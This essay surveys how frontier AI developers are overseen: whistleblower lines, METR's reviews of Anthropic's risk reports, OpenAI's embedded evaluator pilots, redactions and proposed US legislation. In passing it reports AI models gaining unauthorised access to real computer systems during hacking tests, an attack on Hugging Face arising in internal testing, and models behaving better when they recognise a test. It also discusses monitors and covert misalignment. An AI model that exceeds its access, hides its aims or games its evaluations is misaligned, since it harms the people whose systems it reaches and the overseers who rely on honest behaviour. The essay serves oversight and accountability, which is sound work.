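In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too. A company that can't keep its safety staff finds it harder to recruit and to reassure the public. Researchers who leave can also speak more freely, and they stop lending their reputation to decisions they oppose.

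Safety-minded employees who stay often argue that a less careful competitor would take the lead if their employer slowed down. That argument supports the company's pace better than it supports an employee's decision to stay, since one departure won't slow the company much. A stronger reason to stay is that safety-minded employees are the most likely to notice and report a problem. If they all leave, fewer people will be willing to use an anonymous line to the SSC.

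Whether an employee should report a concern internally or resign probably depends on what they object to. Someone who has found a fault in a particular test can still get it fixed from inside and should try, but an employee who objects to the AI race itself, as Coxon did, has little to gain from another internal report. The two options also support each other, because managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who might resign.

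### How much a channel can do

OpenAI's compliance team and Anthropic's RSO run these channels and depend on their companies for their jobs, so the channels are much less independent than the system NASA runs for pilots. Anthropic's rule that a director must receive complaints about the RSO is the best safeguard in either policy, but it applies to only one person's conduct. Employees can also report to California's attorney general, whose office is fully independent of the companies but may not have the technical staff to judge a report quickly.

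A whistleblower channel can only inform a body that has a veto, and at OpenAI a concern may never reach the SSC. Neither company promises to pause a release while it investigates a report, so a model could reach the public before anyone has read the warning. Both companies could promise a short delay when a report alleges that someone skipped a required test.

Whistleblower channels could bring in reports on a wider range of problems than any other body described so far, because anyone on the staff might notice a problem. But staff can't report what AI agents do when no one sees it.

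SB 53 requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting line, but they can decide how well to staff it and, beyond the legal minimum, what to do with the reports. Employees may stop using the line if they believe the company punished a colleague for speaking up, even if the policy hasn't changed.

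## Outside evaluators given access inside AI companies

Some developers have begun to let independent research groups examine internal evidence and publish a judgement. The most active is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In November 2026 OpenAI invited METR and three other groups to work inside the company. None of these evaluators can stop a release, and each developer decides whether to let them in.

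### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its reasons were that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that its training and tests made severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

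Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

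The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

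This is less reassuring than it sounds. Of Anthropic's reasons, METR relied mainly on the one that gets weaker as models improve.

In May METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review probably improved it, but Anthropic had released the model months earlier.

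### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR had much closer access for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

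Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main published evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

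Access to the data mattered because employees' impressions differed so much from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for a training run.

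METR also found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in the public version as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

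The public wording may have been literally true, but Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace among its conditions, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to a doubling. NASA's O-ring briefing similarly omitted the warning about cold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its findings.

### Redactions

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could describe the kinds of evidence left out and state that its conclusions depended on that evidence.

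Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, since anyone worried about the pace of AI research should not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer until 2024 and who, according to Brinsa, holds the post again, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

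Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra says companies could then copy one another's safety methods, and outside scientists could help set standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. The November assessment largely lacks that last benefit. A second evaluator, bound to secrecy, could restore some of it by reading the unredacted evidence and publishing whether it agreed with METR.

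Anthropic also narrowed the investigation while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. A government inspector with a legal right to the records could have insisted on completing it.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

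In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

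Evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Tests of the final model also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its models, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

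Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Without METR's request, Anthropic might have overlooked the fourth incident for much longer.

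### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced its first "embedded assessments" on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the work, which differs considerably between the groups.

| Group | What it examines | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Two public reports |
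| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One public report |

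Apollo has six people working on its embedded evaluations pilot for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its pilot with OpenAI, and sets out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce's staff work at OpenAI, on devices the company provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many old transcripts and some safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

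OpenAI pays Transluce nothing beyond the cost of computing and facilities. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for "cool off periods", which in other industries stop people from moving straight between an auditor and its client. Such a conflict arose in METR's work at Anthropic, where a member of METR's team had discussed a job with the company and received an offer before declining it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without a conflict review that person's work. Goodfire also has a potential conflict of interest, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

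Transluce takes any dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or raise the matter with the committee directly. No one outside OpenAI and its nonprofit can settle a dispute. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the SSC has no known staff of its own and needs information that managers have not filtered.

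Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can tell readers whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction withholds much of what the public would most want to know, since the models behind the Hugging Face attack did their damage during internal testing. If OpenAI shelves a model, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, findings about it may never become public.

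Apollo negotiated a rule that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Is this what Altman promised?

Several AI safety researchers complained that OpenAI's new safety program was not enough, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any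 substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, the standard Altman set in September. Still, it is reasonable to start with a small pilot, and no law required OpenAI to run one.

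Informal conversation also matters more than OpenAI's answer suggests. When OpenAI's staff were puzzled by their agents' messages in May 2026, an outsider reading the internal chat might have asked more questions. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the engineers who worked shifts with the operators knew they were sleeping on duty, but visiting inspectors missed it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will help show whether OpenAI was starting small or retreating from Altman's pledge.

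### How independent the evaluators are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

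Gyges wrote this before METR's reviews that autumn, which count against the charge that METR is too friendly. In them, METR harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence and drew attention to the redactions. But METR still depends on companies for access, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. An evaluator that no developer gives access to has little to show its donors, even if it never takes a developer's money.

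METR and Transluce are more independent than Anthropic's scaling officer or Google's safety councils, because they employ their own staff and reach their own conclusions. They also see far more than ordinary outsiders and can compare practices across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Outside evaluators have no veto. Evaluators who found something alarming at OpenAI could tell the SSC, which can halt a release, and could then publish whatever their agreement with the company allowed. At Anthropic, they would have to persuade the executives, or the directors and trustees who can put pressure on them. The nuclear operators' institute had no veto either, but a utility that refused its inspections could lose its insurance, while an AI company that turned METR away would mainly suffer embarrassment.

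The arrangements could also end easily. OpenAI's are pilots lasting weeks or months. Anthropic's board can change the rules on outside review in the company's safety framework, and nothing guarantees that METR will be chosen again.

### Government evaluators

Congress could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw. By 4 December 2026, its members had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

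The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal closest to Amodei's comparison with banks. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Under the draft, the evaluators would work for the government, which could act on what they found. A company that wanted to remove them would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Government evaluators could also ease the conflict over redactions if they could see commercially sensitive evidence and act on it without disclosing it.

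Government evaluators would have other weaknesses. A new AI regulator could end up as short of engineers as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, because it would have to compete for a small group of experts whom developers pay very well. Its leaders might also face political pressure to favour speed, much as NASA's administrator could overrule the technical authorities to keep to a schedule. Independent groups such as METR would therefore still be useful, partly to check the government's evaluators.

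Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they would have in about three years at their earlier rate.
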